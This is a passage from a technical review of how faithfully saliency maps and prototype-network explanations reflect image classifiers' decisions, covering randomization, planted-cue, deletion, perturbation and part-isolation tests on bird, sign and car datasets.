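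Researchers still use scrambling, but they have become more cautious about its scores. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) applied the original test and both repaired versions to Grad-CAM on three architectures. All the values were zero or very small, and the paper concludes that these measures do not suit Grad-CAM. *AgroVisNet* (2026), on plant diseases, and *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) inspect the maps instead. In both, Grad-CAM's maps became nearly uniform when the researchers scrambled the classifier's last stages, as expected, since Grad-CAM computes its map from those stages. This confirms that the maps depend on the weights, but not that they mark the right pixels.

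### Planting the decisive cue

In a stricter test, the experimenter knows where in the image the network's evidence is. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained networks for such a test on bird photographs. They used a classifier trained on CUB to find pairs of species that are easily confused, such as two kinds of tern, and collected 1,200 new photographs of each species from Flickr. They reassigned the labels at random, so that nothing about the bird predicted the label. Then they chose one of the two labels and altered part of every photograph that had it, for example by adding a watermark, blurring an area or shifting its colours.

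A network can beat chance on these photographs only by using the alteration or its absence. With 200 test photographs for each pair, luck cannot plausibly produce an accuracy of 95%, and 70 of the 100 networks exceeded that figure. For these networks, a map should place nearly all of its score inside the region where the alteration can appear. Zhou and colleagues measured the share as

Attr% = Σ_(i in region) |s_i| / Σ_(all i) |s_i|

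where s_i is the map's score for pixel i.

None of the methods tested (gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) came consistently close to 100%. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% inside regions that covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a map of random scores. The methods also detected some kinds of alteration better than others.

This standard is hard for some methods to meet. A network can be 95% accurate and still respond slightly to the bird, and a gradient would correctly record that response. Grad-CAM's coarse cells will also inevitably extend past the edges of a small watermark. But someone using a map to find an unknown watermark needs the watermark to stand out, and even SHAP put nearly a third of its score on pixels that carried no information about the label.

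Planting a cue does not guarantee that a network uses it. In an earlier experiment, the background of each picture matched its label perfectly, and the experimenters expected correct maps to highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on those pictures could also classify accurately from the foreground alone. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes a network that reached 100% training accuracy from objects at the edge of the image and ignored equally informative ones in the centre. A benchmark that counted both sets of objects as the correct answer would have wrongly penalised a map that left the centre blank. Random labels avoid this problem because no useful cue exists outside the altered region. *AttributionLab* instead uses data and networks designed by hand, so the correct answer is known exactly, but this may favour methods that suit such artificial networks.

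In all these tests the experimenter knows what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, considered a user who doesn't know what to look for. They trained some networks to sort hand X-rays by the patient's stage of development, and gave every training image from before puberty a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on the signal if adding it to images from other classes changed the prediction to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time. In normal networks, this happened less than 10% of the time. They ran similar experiments on knee X-rays and dog photographs.

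When the images contained the signal and the experimenters knew what it was, gradient-based maps could reveal the tag or the stripes, though they did less well with the blur. When the images did not contain it, the maps could not conclusively separate the faulty networks from the normal ones. No map can highlight a tag that is absent from the picture, so this second result is not really a failure of faithfulness, but it does limit what maps are good for. To detect the tag, a user has to suspect it, find an image that contains it and compute the map for the class it was paired with. Zhou and colleagues point out that once a user suspects a cue, comparing the network's predictions with and without it measures its effect directly. The wolf classifier of Ribeiro and colleagues was an unusually favourable case, since its cue, the snow, was plainly visible.

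More troubling, some maps highlighted the planted signal even when the network did not rely on it. A bright tag on a dark X-ray has sharp edges, so a method that partly copies the image would probably highlight the tag whether or not the network used it. In a blinded study with 200 participants, explanations helped people detect a faulty network only if they had been told about the possible signals. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some post hoc methods may be able to detect signals that the user does not know about.

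### Removing the highlighted pixels

A deletion test needs no planted cue. The software removes pixels from highest score to lowest, records the probability of the predicted class after each step and reports the area under the resulting curve. A small area means that the probability fell quickly. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area is better.

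In the sign-language study, deleting pixels in Grad-CAM's order gave an area of 0.081, compared with 0.211 for a random order. The insertion areas were 0.888 for Grad-CAM and 0.605 for a random order. In *AgroVisNet*, which classifies diseased leaves, the insertion areas were 0.932 for Grad-CAM and 0.925 for a variant of it, but a random order already reached 0.902. Leaves dominate these photographs, so almost any pixels help to restore the prediction. *AgroVisNet* treats insertion as more informative than deletion for such images, and insertion also favours its maps.

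As with occlusion, the probability may fall only because the altered photograph looks unusual. In 2019 Hooker and colleagues proposed a method to avoid this problem, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It removes the highest-ranked pixels from every image in the dataset and trains a new network on what remains. Because the new network has been trained on images with missing pixels, any loss of accuracy should come from lost information. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) summarises the 2019 finding that several saliency methods did about as well as a random ranking of the pixels.

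That finding is weaker evidence against saliency maps than it first appears. Suppose a classifier recognises a woodpecker by its red crown, although the barred back would have served equally well. A faithful map marks the crown. A new network trained on images without the crown learns to use the back and is just as accurate, so the map fails the ROAR test. Zhou and colleagues make the general objection that ROAR measures which pixels carry information that no other pixels can replace, whereas a saliency map is supposed to explain one particular network.

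Ordinary deletion has a similar weakness. If either the crown or the back is enough for the classifier, removing whichever the map ranks first changes nothing, so that feature appears useless. Later work found that filling the holes with a fixed value can also distort the results, and methods such as ROAD are designed to keep the altered images closer to natural ones. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* lists other choices that affect the outcome, including how large a piece to remove at a time and whether to track the predicted class or the true one. Ghorbani and colleagues showed in 2019 that someone can manipulate the saliency map itself by making small changes to the input image.

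### Vision transformers

Most of the early experiments did not involve vision transformers, which mix information between tokens and so make it harder to trace a decision back to a location in the image. Their layers compute attention weights, which set how much each token draws on the others, and people often display these weights as a saliency map. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) agree with studies that found such maps give little insight into the decision.

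Recent removal tests support this view. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) divides each image into 196 patches and blacks them out one at a time, once from the most important to the least and once in reverse. A good ranking should make the probability fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second, so the paper subtracts one area from the other. These are the results for ImageNet:

| Method | Area, least important removed first | Area, most important removed first | Difference |
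|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.474 | 0.205 | 0.269 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.514 | 0.174 | 0.340 |
| AGCAM | 0.530 | 0.161 | 0.369 |
| BiCAM | 0.548 | 0.165 | 0.382 |

Attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all the layers, came last in both orders. BiCAM, the paper's own method, had the largest difference. But AGCAM did slightly better when the most important patches were removed first, so it would have ranked first if the paper had reported only this common form of the deletion test.

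Scaling the scores can also change which network scores higher. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) studied vision transformers after pruning, which removes many of their weights. On 2,000 images, the unpruned network's maps scored 0.20 higher on insertion than a random order. Training the pruned networks by distillation, in which they learn to imitate another network's outputs, raised this advantage by 0.05 with 70% of the weights removed and by 0.03 with 90% removed. When the researchers instead divided each insertion area by the network's confidence in the intact image, the pruned networks scored lower than the original. Jeanneret and colleagues recommend an adjustment of this kind whenever a test compares different networks, because a more confident network has a higher curve regardless of how good its maps are.

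Jeanneret and colleagues also built a transformer that needs no post hoc map. In their Hindered Transformer (HiT), the image patches never exchange information. A separate token collects a contribution from every patch in every layer, and the logit is a weighted sum of these contributions. A patch's score on the map is the sum of its weighted contributions across the layers, so the scores are terms in the network's own calculation, like the points in a prototype explanation. They report better insertion and deletion results than post hoc methods on six datasets, including CUB, with what they call a reasonable loss of performance. A HiT map shows how much each patch contributed, but not why it contributed that amount.

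### Eight criteria for one property

Many papers now report several faithfulness scores. *Learn to Rank* (2026), which introduces a saliency method for vision transformers, compares methods on eight measures besides running time. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that such measures are not rough estimates of the same quantity, so agreement among them need not settle how faithful a method is. They rewrote eight published criteria in a common form with three parts: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results.

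| Criterion | What a faithful explanation should achieve |
|---|---|
| Infidelity | Its scores predict how much the output changes under each perturbation |
| Faithfulness correlation | Its summed scores rise and fall with the changes caused by replacing sets of features |
| Comprehensiveness | Removing the selected features lowers the output |
| AOPC | Removing features in ranked order lowers the output quickly |
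| PGI | Disturbing the top features changes the output a lot |
| Sufficiency | The selected features alone keep the output high |
| Insertion | Restoring features in ranked order raises the output quickly |
| PGU | Disturbing all the other features changes the output little |

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the others. A hypothetical classifier shows how this happens for two of these measures. It gives "woodpecker" a probability of 0.6 if the head or the wing is visible, and adds 0.4 if the breast is visible, so the probability is 1 when everything is visible. One explanation selects the head and another selects the breast.

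| Explanation | Probability with only this part visible | Probability with only this part hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Breast | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The head ranks higher on sufficiency because it preserves more of the probability when shown alone. The breast ranks higher on comprehensiveness because hiding the head changes nothing while the wing is visible. Both rankings are correct, since sufficiency measures how far a region produces the prediction by itself and comprehensiveness measures how hard the region is to replace.

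Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a single requirement that leaves several choices open. An explanation has to be accurate about the model, but highlighting a set of pixels could mean either that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. Which meaning to test depends on how the explanation will be used. A developer who wants to know whether a classifier would still work without a watermark should test dependence. Shanklin and colleagues' own example is American lenders, who have to give the main reasons for refusing credit. Official guidance forbids leaving out a principal reason, so a test that overlooked omissions would be hard to defend.

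All eight criteria compare the model's outputs on different inputs. None tests whether the explanation was part of the computation, which Shanklin and colleagues mention as a competing definition of faithfulness. Under that definition, the weighted sum in a prototype network or in HiT is faithful by construction, and no post hoc map can be faithful. The framework also leaves out ROAR, because retraining changes the model itself. It therefore explains why removal tests disagree with one another, but not why they disagree with scrambling tests.

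### The evidence for each method

Plain gradients depend on the trained weights and accurately measure the effect of a tiny change in a pixel. Blurring experiments by Binder and colleagues showed that they are a poor guide to the regions a prediction depends on. Noise probably improved their results in the early scrambling tests. SmoothGrad removes some of the noise, but it did not reliably locate the planted cues either.

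With integrated gradients and gradient times input, most of the information about the network is in the signs of the scores. A map that shows only the size of each score can display a clear bird even when the network has learned nothing. It is therefore better to show positive and negative scores in different colours.

The seemingly contradictory results for guided backpropagation may be compatible. If the method mainly shows the visual structures that the network's filters respond to, its maps would differ between networks trained to attend to different objects, and blurring the marked areas would damage the prediction, but the maps would still look nearly the same for every class. If so, guided backpropagation can help show where an image contains detail the network can use, but it cannot explain why the network predicted one woodpecker species rather than another.

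Several versions of relevance propagation do well in removal tests, and on vision transformers the method clearly outperforms attention rollout. Attention rollout has the weakest record of the methods tested on transformers. The rules of relevance propagation differ so much between versions that a good result for one is weak evidence about another.

Grad-CAM responds to changes in the weights and usually does better than a random order in removal tests, sometimes by a wide margin. These results support using it to find the general area of an image that a prediction depends on. Its cells are too coarse to show whether the network used the crown or the eye, and it did not reliably confine its scores to the planted regions.

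LIME and SHAP work from the network's outputs, so they generally produce different maps for networks with different outputs. SHAP had the best result in the planted-cue experiments, with 69% of its score in the right region, so it is a reasonable way to look for a suspicious area. A user can then confirm the area by editing the image and rerunning the network.

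## Does the highlighted patch contain what produced the score?

A prototype explanation draws one box on the new photograph and another on a training photograph. The network compares two latent patches, and the boxes come from enlarging a similarity map afterwards. Readers will naturally assume instead that the network compared the pixels in the two boxes. Wolf and colleagues built a small network in which such a map highlights the wrong corner, but only experiments can show how misleading the boxes are in networks trained on photographs.

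In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) calculated how much of a photograph can influence a latent patch in the feature extractors of earlier prototype networks. The average was 100% for most extractors, and the lowest figure was about 70%, for VGG19. The standard box surrounds only the top 5% of the enlarged map. The method of drawing the box also assumes that the grid of latent patches keeps the layout of the photograph. If a final layer swapped the grid's rows and columns, the network would find the same best matches and compute the same logits, but the boxes would move. Xu-Darme and colleagues note that ProtoPNet's code computes the receptive field but never uses it.

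With a wide receptive field, distant pixels can affect a score, but they may have little effect in practice. Luo and colleagues found that a pixel's influence decreases with distance from the centre of the field.

### A sticky note on every stop sign

In *This looks more like that* (2021), Gautam, Höhne and colleagues tested whether the standard pictures reveal a cue that a network certainly uses. They added a yellow square, resembling a sticky note, to every stop sign in a training set of five traffic-sign classes, then trained a ProtoPNet on it. The network recognised every stop sign with the square but only 6.5% of those without it. Yet none of the pictures for the ten stop-sign prototypes clearly marked the square. Prototypes 6 and 8 seemed to cover part of it, so Gautam and colleagues removed those two and retrained the final weights.

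| Test images | Original network | Prototypes 6 and 8 removed | Final weights retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs with the square | 100% | 21.6% | 88.8% |
| Stop signs without it | 6.5% | 38.2% | 38.2% |

Retraining the final weights cannot teach the network new features. Accuracy recovered only on signs with the square, so the remaining prototypes must have been responding to the square too, although their pictures did not show it. This conclusion rests on accuracy alone, not on any saliency map.

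They also simulated an attack by putting the square on 15% of the stop signs and relabelling those as speed limits. The trained network then recognised only 1% of stop signs that had the square. From the pictures, a single speed-limit prototype appeared to cause the errors, but removing it raised the figure only to 6.5%, and retraining the final weights lowered it to 2.5%.

To get better pictures, Gautam and colleagues developed prototypical relevance propagation, or PRP. It is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that starts from a prototype's similarity score instead of a logit. The whole score goes to the best-matching latent patch, and PRP then divides it among the patch's channels:

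share of channel c = [1 / (d_c + ε)] / Σ_k [1 / (d_k + ε)]

Here d_c is the squared difference between patch and prototype in channel c, and ε is a small constant. If a patch had only two channels, with squared differences of 0.01 and 0.03, the first would receive about three quarters of the score and the second about one quarter. PRP then passes the relevance back to the pixels, mostly by the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0. Dividing the score among channels this way is a choice, and it means that a channel close to zero in both the patch and the prototype counts as a good match and receives a large share, even though neither contains much of whatever the channel represents.

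For a network trained with the square on half the stop signs, the PRP maps marked the square for all ten prototypes, seven of them strongly. In a public dataset, 15–20% of the horse photographs carry a photographer's watermark. For one prototype, the standard picture highlighted a corner containing both grass and the watermark, while the PRP map highlighted the watermark's text. Since removing prototypes had not repaired the networks, Gautam and colleagues used the maps to find the altered training images. They treated each image's ten PRP maps as ten views of it and sorted the images into two groups. In each of three experiments, the best sorting method separated altered from clean images with at least 98% accuracy.

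### Deleting the highest-ranked pixels

Xu-Darme and colleagues extended the comparison to ProtoTree and to photographs of birds and cars. They ranked pixels by the standard enlarged map, by PRP, and by SmoothGrad multiplied by the pixel values. Then they masked the highest-ranked pixels in steps of 0.1% of the image, up to 2%, and recorded

τ(a) = s̃ / s

where s is the prototype's original best score and s̃ is its score at the same grid position after masking a share a of the image. They stopped at 2% because networks can behave unpredictably on heavily masked photographs. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, 2% is about 1,000 pixels, roughly the area that corresponds to one latent patch.

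The table gives the area under the resulting curve, scaled so that 200 means masking had no effect. Lower values are better. In each pair, the first number is for the prototypes' own training photographs and the second is for matching patches in test photographs.

| Network and data | Standard map | PRP | SmoothGrad × pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet (VGG19), cropped birds | 82 / 148 | 77 / 139 | 74 / 136 |
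| ProtoPNet (ResNet50), cropped birds | 78 / 142 | 62 / 121 | 74 / 132 |
| ProtoPNet (ResNet50), cars | 91 / 176 | 61 / 136 | 68 / 141 |
| ProtoTree (ResNet50), birds | 196 / 190 | 153 / 130 | 181 / 164 |
| ProtoTree (ResNet50), cars | 192 / 181 | 150 / 142 | 175 / 168 |

The standard map did worst in every row. For ProtoTree on birds, a value of 196 means the similarity stayed at about 98% of its original level on average while the supposedly decisive pixels disappeared. The gaps are much smaller for ProtoPNet on birds, probably because those photographs were cropped to the bird, so even a badly placed box is likely to cover something relevant.

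PRP's values for ProtoTree are still high. Xu-Darme and colleagues continued masking up to 10% of the image. For ProtoTree, the average similarity fell below a fifth of its original value after about 7% of the image had been masked, compared with less than 2% for ProtoPNet with ResNet50. PRP therefore finds the relevant pixels, but a ProtoTree prototype depends on a larger area than a small crop can show.

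For a second test, Xu-Darme and colleagues used the outline of each bird included in CUB. They took the top 2% of pixels from each map and counted the picture as background if less than 5% of those pixels fell on the bird. The table gives the share of pictures counted as background.

| Network | Pictures | Standard map | SmoothGrad × pixels | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree (ResNet50) | Prototypes | 35.4% | 8.7% | 0.5% |
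| ProtoTree (ResNet50) | Test patches | 51.9% | 14.5% | 0.5% |
| ProtoPNet (ResNet50) | Prototypes | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| ProtoPNet (ResNet50) | Test patches | 8.8% | 6.1% | 8.0% |
| ProtoPNet (VGG19) | Prototypes | 15.4% | 11.4% | 10.0% |
| ProtoPNet (VGG19) | Test patches | 23.3% | 19.9% | 16.6% |

More than a third of ProtoTree's prototypes seemed to show background under the standard drawing, but only one did under PRP. A developer who trusted the standard pictures might have discarded a network that was using the birds. Nauta and colleagues found a green leaf among ProtoTree's prototypes and took it to reveal a real bias. The PRP result casts doubt on that interpretation too, because the box may have missed the bird.

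However, the figure of 0.5% depends on PRP being right, and SmoothGrad gives 8.7% for the same prototypes. PRP did better in the deletion test, which supports its figure. But the criterion is lenient, since a picture passes with only 5% of its pixels on the bird. A method that tends to mark sharp edges would also pass more easily, because a bird usually has more sharp edges than a blurred background. ProtoPNet with VGG19 still has 10% of its prototypes on the background under PRP, so some networks probably do have this bias.

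### Changing only the pixels outside the box

If a box contains everything that produced a score, changing the rest of the photograph should not change the score. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested this on the CUB test photographs in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. For each photograph, they took the prototype with the highest score and drew a box around the highest 10% of values in its enlarged map. They then altered the pixels outside the box in 40 small steps, using the gradient to choose the changes that would lower the score most.

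They recorded four effects. Location change is 1 minus the overlap between the old and new boxes. The overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Rank change is how many more prototypes of other species outscore the original one. Activation change is the percentage by which the original prototype's score falls. The fourth effect is the fall in the network's accuracy, in percentage points.

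| Network | Location change | Rank change | Activation change | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 13.5 | 23.7% | 8.2 |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 2.9 | 3.4% | 5.8 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 4.5 | 11.2% | 4.8 |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 12.7 | 6.5% | 12.1 |

ProtoPNet's best match lost almost a quarter of its score although no pixel in the box had changed. TesNet, which projects latent patches onto its prototypes instead of measuring distances, lost very little. It was about as robust when Sacha and colleagues retrained it without its special loss terms, so they suspect that its similarity measure makes it robust. The feature extractor also matters. ProtoPNet's score changed by only 7.0% with VGG16, which has a narrower receptive field than the ResNet34 used for the table.

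The networks are hard to compare directly from the table because each has its own similarity formula, so a 10% fall in score means different things for different networks. ProtoPNet also normally has about ten times as many prototypes as ProtoPool, so more of them could overtake the one ranked first. The alterations are a worst case that no ordinary photograph would contain, so they prove that pixels outside the box can change the score a good deal, but not that they usually do.

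### Saliency maps in prototype explanations

Gautam and colleagues, like Xu-Darme and colleagues, used a saliency method to correct the pictures of a network that was meant to make such methods unnecessary. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) describes the drawing step as a post hoc method that is not tied to any particular model, and uses PRP instead of the enlarged map for ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net. A reader who wants to know which part of the bird produced a score therefore has to rely on a saliency method, which is open to the same doubts here as elsewhere.

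PRP does not always improve on the enlarged map it replaces. Gautam and colleagues compared the two with an insertion test, which starts from random noise and tracks the similarity score as the image's pixels are restored. PRP did better in their experiments on stop signs. Carmichael and colleagues repeated the test on birds with two shortened feature extractors. With ResNet18, PRP recovered the full score after 25.4% of the pixels were restored, against 96.8% for the enlarged map. With ResNet50, PRP required all the pixels, against 97.8% for the enlarged map, and its area under the curve was also worse, at 0.34 against 0.42. Anyone who uses PRP therefore needs to test it on their own network.

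Schlinge and colleagues include such a check, adapted from a test by Sacha and colleagues. They draw a box around the top 5% of the PRP map, add mild random noise to the pixels outside it, and measure how far the similarity score and its location change. Random noise is milder than changes chosen to do damage, so this comes closer to testing whether the box is adequate under ordinary conditions.

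### Training the network to fit the box

Instead of correcting the picture, one can change the network so that the picture becomes more accurate. Sacha and colleagues do this by passing each training photograph through the network twice, the second time with everything outside a prototype's box masked. An additional loss penalises any difference between the two similarity maps, S and S̄:

L_align = ‖S − S̄‖

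They also cover random rectangles in half the training photographs with grey or noise, which trains the network to classify birds that are partly hidden.

For ProtoPNet, the two measures together cut the location change from 24.0% to 8.5% and the activation change from 23.7% to 1.7%, with no loss of accuracy. Random masking alone reduced the activation change to 5.0% and raised accuracy from 76.4% to 78.6%. It adds almost nothing to the training time, whereas the alignment loss adds about 40%. ProtoPool hardly improved, with its location change falling from 31.8% to 30.0%. Sacha and colleagues suggest this may be because its similarity score subtracts the average of the map.

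These repairs reduce the influence of distant pixels but do not rule it out. Training with masked photographs may also make a network more resistant to altered pixels in general, which would improve its results on this test even if its boxes were no better placed.

### Boxes that match the receptive field

Carmichael and colleagues designed PixPNet so that no pixel outside the highlighted box can affect the score. The box they draw is the exact receptive field of the matched latent patch. They take the latent patches from an earlier layer of the feature extractor, where receptive fields are smaller, because otherwise the box would usually cover the whole photograph.

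PixPNet becomes less accurate as its receptive field shrinks. On uncropped CUB photographs, it classified 81.8% of the birds correctly with a field of 100% of the image, 79.8% with a field of 52.5%, and 75.3% with a field averaging 9.7%. Carmichael and colleagues describe PixPNet as the only prototype network that truly locates parts of objects, but their most accurate version cannot do so because its guaranteed box is the entire picture. Even 9.7% of a photograph 224 pixels wide is a square about 70 pixels across, which could hold a small bird's head and much of its breast.

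Of these versions, the one with the smallest boxes needed 13.0% of the pixels restored in the new map's order to recover the original similarity, compared with 84.1% in the enlarged map's order. Pixels outside the box cannot affect the similarity, but the box does not show which pixels inside it did.

### Encoding each part on its own

In a vision transformer every token can take in information from every other, so cutting the network short helps less. In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) measured how much the features of one part reveal about the others by training a simple classifier to predict attributes such as bill colour from the features of a single part. With DINOv3, a recent pretrained transformer, features from the wing predicted attributes of the head almost as well as features from the head did. Some of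 this could be legitimate inference, because a bird's wing is a clue to its species and so to its head. As a control, they masked the rest of the photograph before encoding the part, so that no information could leak in from elsewhere. Features from one part then predicted the attributes of another much less accurately, so the transformer must have carried information between parts.

In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) tested how far prototype networks depend on this leakage. They encoded each region named in an explanation with all other tokens removed, and checked whether the network could still classify the bird. They also retrained the last layers under the same restriction. In a separate test on intact networks, they replaced a region with the average colour and measured how much of its score remained. The figures below are for CUB.

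| Network, with a transformer | Normal accuracy | Regions isolated | Isolated and retrained | Score left after hiding the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% | 83.7% |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% | 83.7% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% | 82.5% |

The last column shows most directly whether the highlighted patch produced the score. Removing the patch left more than four fifths of the score intact in all three networks.

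The loss of accuracy is harder to interpret, since isolated regions are unlike the images these networks were trained on. Retraining partly answers this objection, and a classifier that already encoded its groups of features separately lost only 5 points under isolation. ProtoViT's near-total failure also partly reflects how little of the bird each prototype covers. Each prototype is limited to four tokens, and the model's accuracy under isolation rose to 44.8% when Tomczyk and colleagues gave it larger parts.

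Their own network, IsoPartFormer, divides the bird into up to six parts without using part labels and encodes each part separately. Information passes between parts only in additional terms, each computed from one pair of parts and credited to that pair. The logit for class c is an exact sum:

z_c = Σ_k s·w_k·(cos(f_k, P_ck) − 1) + Σ_uv (s′/E)·(cos(f_uv, Q_c,uv) − 1)

Here f_k is the vector for part k, P_ck is the prototype of that part for class c, and w_k is the part's share of the bird's area. The second sum does the same for each of the E pairs, with prototypes Q. The constants s and s′ are learned. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so no term is positive, and a part supports a class by lowering its score less than it lowers its rivals' scores. If s·w_k is 10 and the head's cosine is 0.9 for one species and 0.7 for another, the head lowers their scores by 1 and 3 points, a difference of 2 in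 favour of the first. The explanation reports each term's advantage over the average of the next three classes.

In a swap test, Tomczyk and colleagues replaced one part with the same part from a photograph of another class. On the datasets with closely related classes, the term for the swapped part then favoured the donor's class in 57–80% of cases and the original class in at most 0.5%. The terms for other parts barely changed. In a removal test on 200 birds, they compared the contribution that each explanation assigned to a part with the effect of removing that part. The rank correlation was 0.94 for IsoPartFormer, 0.17 for ProtoPNet and 0.11 for ProtoViT. IsoPartFormer's high value is largely expected, because its logit is a sum of separately computed terms, so the low values for the other two networks are more informative.

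Isolation reduced accuracy only slightly. On CUB, IsoPartFormer scored 91.9%, compared with 92.6% for the same design with unrestricted attention. Across the three datasets with this comparison, the largest loss was 3.2 points. This is a much better trade-off than PixPNet's, although IsoPartFormer also relies on a far larger pretrained network.

The guarantee has limits. The step that divides the bird into parts uses features of the whole photograph, so which pixels count as "head" can still depend on the rest of the picture. The prototypes are learned vectors, which the explanation illustrates with the closest matching parts from training photographs, so the displayed comparison is less exact than one based on projection. Each term also covers a whole part, so a user would still need a saliency map or an edited photograph to find out whether the crown or the eye produced the head's score.

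## Does similarity to the network mean resemblance to a person?

Even if a box marks exactly the part of the photograph that produced a score, the reader sees only two patches side by side and has to work out what made the network score them as similar. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) that such an explanation can work only if the network scores two patches as similar exactly when they look similar to a person. Otherwise the reader would have to interpret the latent patches, which come from an opaque feature extractor.

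This condition may be stricter than necessary. A good bird classifier should tell apart two sparrows that look identical to most people, so a low similarity score between them is not a fault. But people rely on the condition when they take a high score as a sign of visible resemblance, or when they expect two nearly identical photographs to get nearly identical explanations. Hoffmann and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on CUB and found that both assumptions can fail.

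### A head that matches a stomach

They started with a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that the network had matched in a sensible place, such as the head of a bird of the same species. Then they looked for a small change to the pixels that would move the match elsewhere, by maximising

L = (average similarity in the target cells) − (average similarity in the original cells)

where the cells are positions in the similarity map. On a scale from 0 to 255, no colour value could change by more than 8, which is too little for a person to notice. After 40 small steps guided by the gradient, the head prototype matched the bird's stomach, in one example even more strongly than it had matched the head. The altered photographs all kept their correct labels.

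The unchanged label is expected, because ProtoPNet's output doesn't depend on where in the image a prototype's best match lies. If the match moves from the head to the stomach without weakening, the logit stays about the same, but the explanation becomes absurd.

To measure how often this works, Hoffmann and colleagues took 200 correctly classified photographs and tried to move each of the five best matches. They counted a photograph as a success if at least one match moved. The method succeeded on 99.5% of photographs with ResNet-18 as the feature extractor and on 93.0% with ResNet-34. The labels were no more robust than the explanations, since noise of the same maximum size aimed at the label reduced both networks' accuracy to 0%. Neural networks in general have this weakness, and a prototype layer evidently does not remove it. Ordinary photographs don't contain noise designed to mislead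 the network, so these success rates are weak evidence of how often a normal match is absurd.

Training on altered photographs helped by lowering the success rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3% with ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% with ResNet-34.

### Photographs that differ only in compression

The second experiment used JPEG compression instead of specially designed noise. This compression makes image files smaller and leaves traces that people barely notice. Hoffmann and colleagues chose 100 of the 200 species at random, stored their photographs as JPEGs at 20% quality, and trained three ProtoPNets on these and the unaltered photographs of the other 100 species. They then showed the networks test photographs of the chosen species with and without the compression.

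Prototypes matched the expected parts of the bird with high scores on the compressed versions, but their scores dropped sharply on the originals. Some scores dropped proportionally more than others, so two versions that look the same to a person often had different best-matching prototypes, and therefore different explanations.

The networks classified 80% to 82% of test photographs correctly when the photographs of the same 100 species were compressed, but only 45% to 50% when none were. If accuracy on the other 100 species stayed the same, accuracy on those 100 must have fallen to between 9% and 18%. Apparently the networks had learned to use compression as a sign that a bird belonged to one of those 100 species.

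The explanations did not reveal this. A box can in principle mark a sticky note on a stop sign, but it can't single out compression, which affects the whole picture. A reader would see matching heads and wings and assume they were the reason. The experimenters had arranged the data to produce this result, but they point out that something similar could happen by accident when a dataset combines images from different sources.

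Compressing a random half of the training images, regardless of species, largely solved the problem. Accuracy was then 76% to 78% on original photographs and 75% to 77% on compressed ones. The scores still varied between the two versions, but much less. However, a developer can use this remedy only for a cue somebody has already thought of.

Hoffmann and colleagues present their results as "a call for caution" and do not dispute that prototypes are generally useful. They consider the problem mild for bird images, because anyone can tell a stomach from a head. They worry more about medical images, where a poor match is harder to recognise.

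### Recognising birds by car parts

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, changed the prototypes instead of the photographs. They trained ProtoViT, a prototype network for vision transformers, to recognise the birds in CUB. Then they replaced every prototype with the most similar group of latent patches from a collection of car photographs, and trained the network further to adjust to the replacements. For comparison, they also took replacements from 2,044 photographs of 13 bird species not in CUB. They also tried a simpler method, using car photographs for the projection step during training. The table gives the accuracy on CUB, averaged over five runs.

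| Feature extractor | Original bird prototypes | Replaced by other birds | Replaced by cars | Cars in projection step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% | 68.6% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% | 77.1% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% | 74.5% |

The best network lost only 1.5 points when it had to recognise birds by car parts, and it did as well with car parts as with parts of unfamiliar birds. The car collection is several times larger than the collection of unfamiliar birds, so the search had more patches to choose from, which may have improved the result for car parts. DeiT-Tiny, the smallest network, lost the most, at 6.7 points.

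This result is less strange given how the final layer works. It receives about 2,000 similarity scores and learns how to weight them. The scores only have to differ consistently between species, so it does not matter whether the stored vectors came from birds. The feature extractor had already learned to separate the species during normal training. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that the prototypes mean anything to a person, even in unaltered networks.

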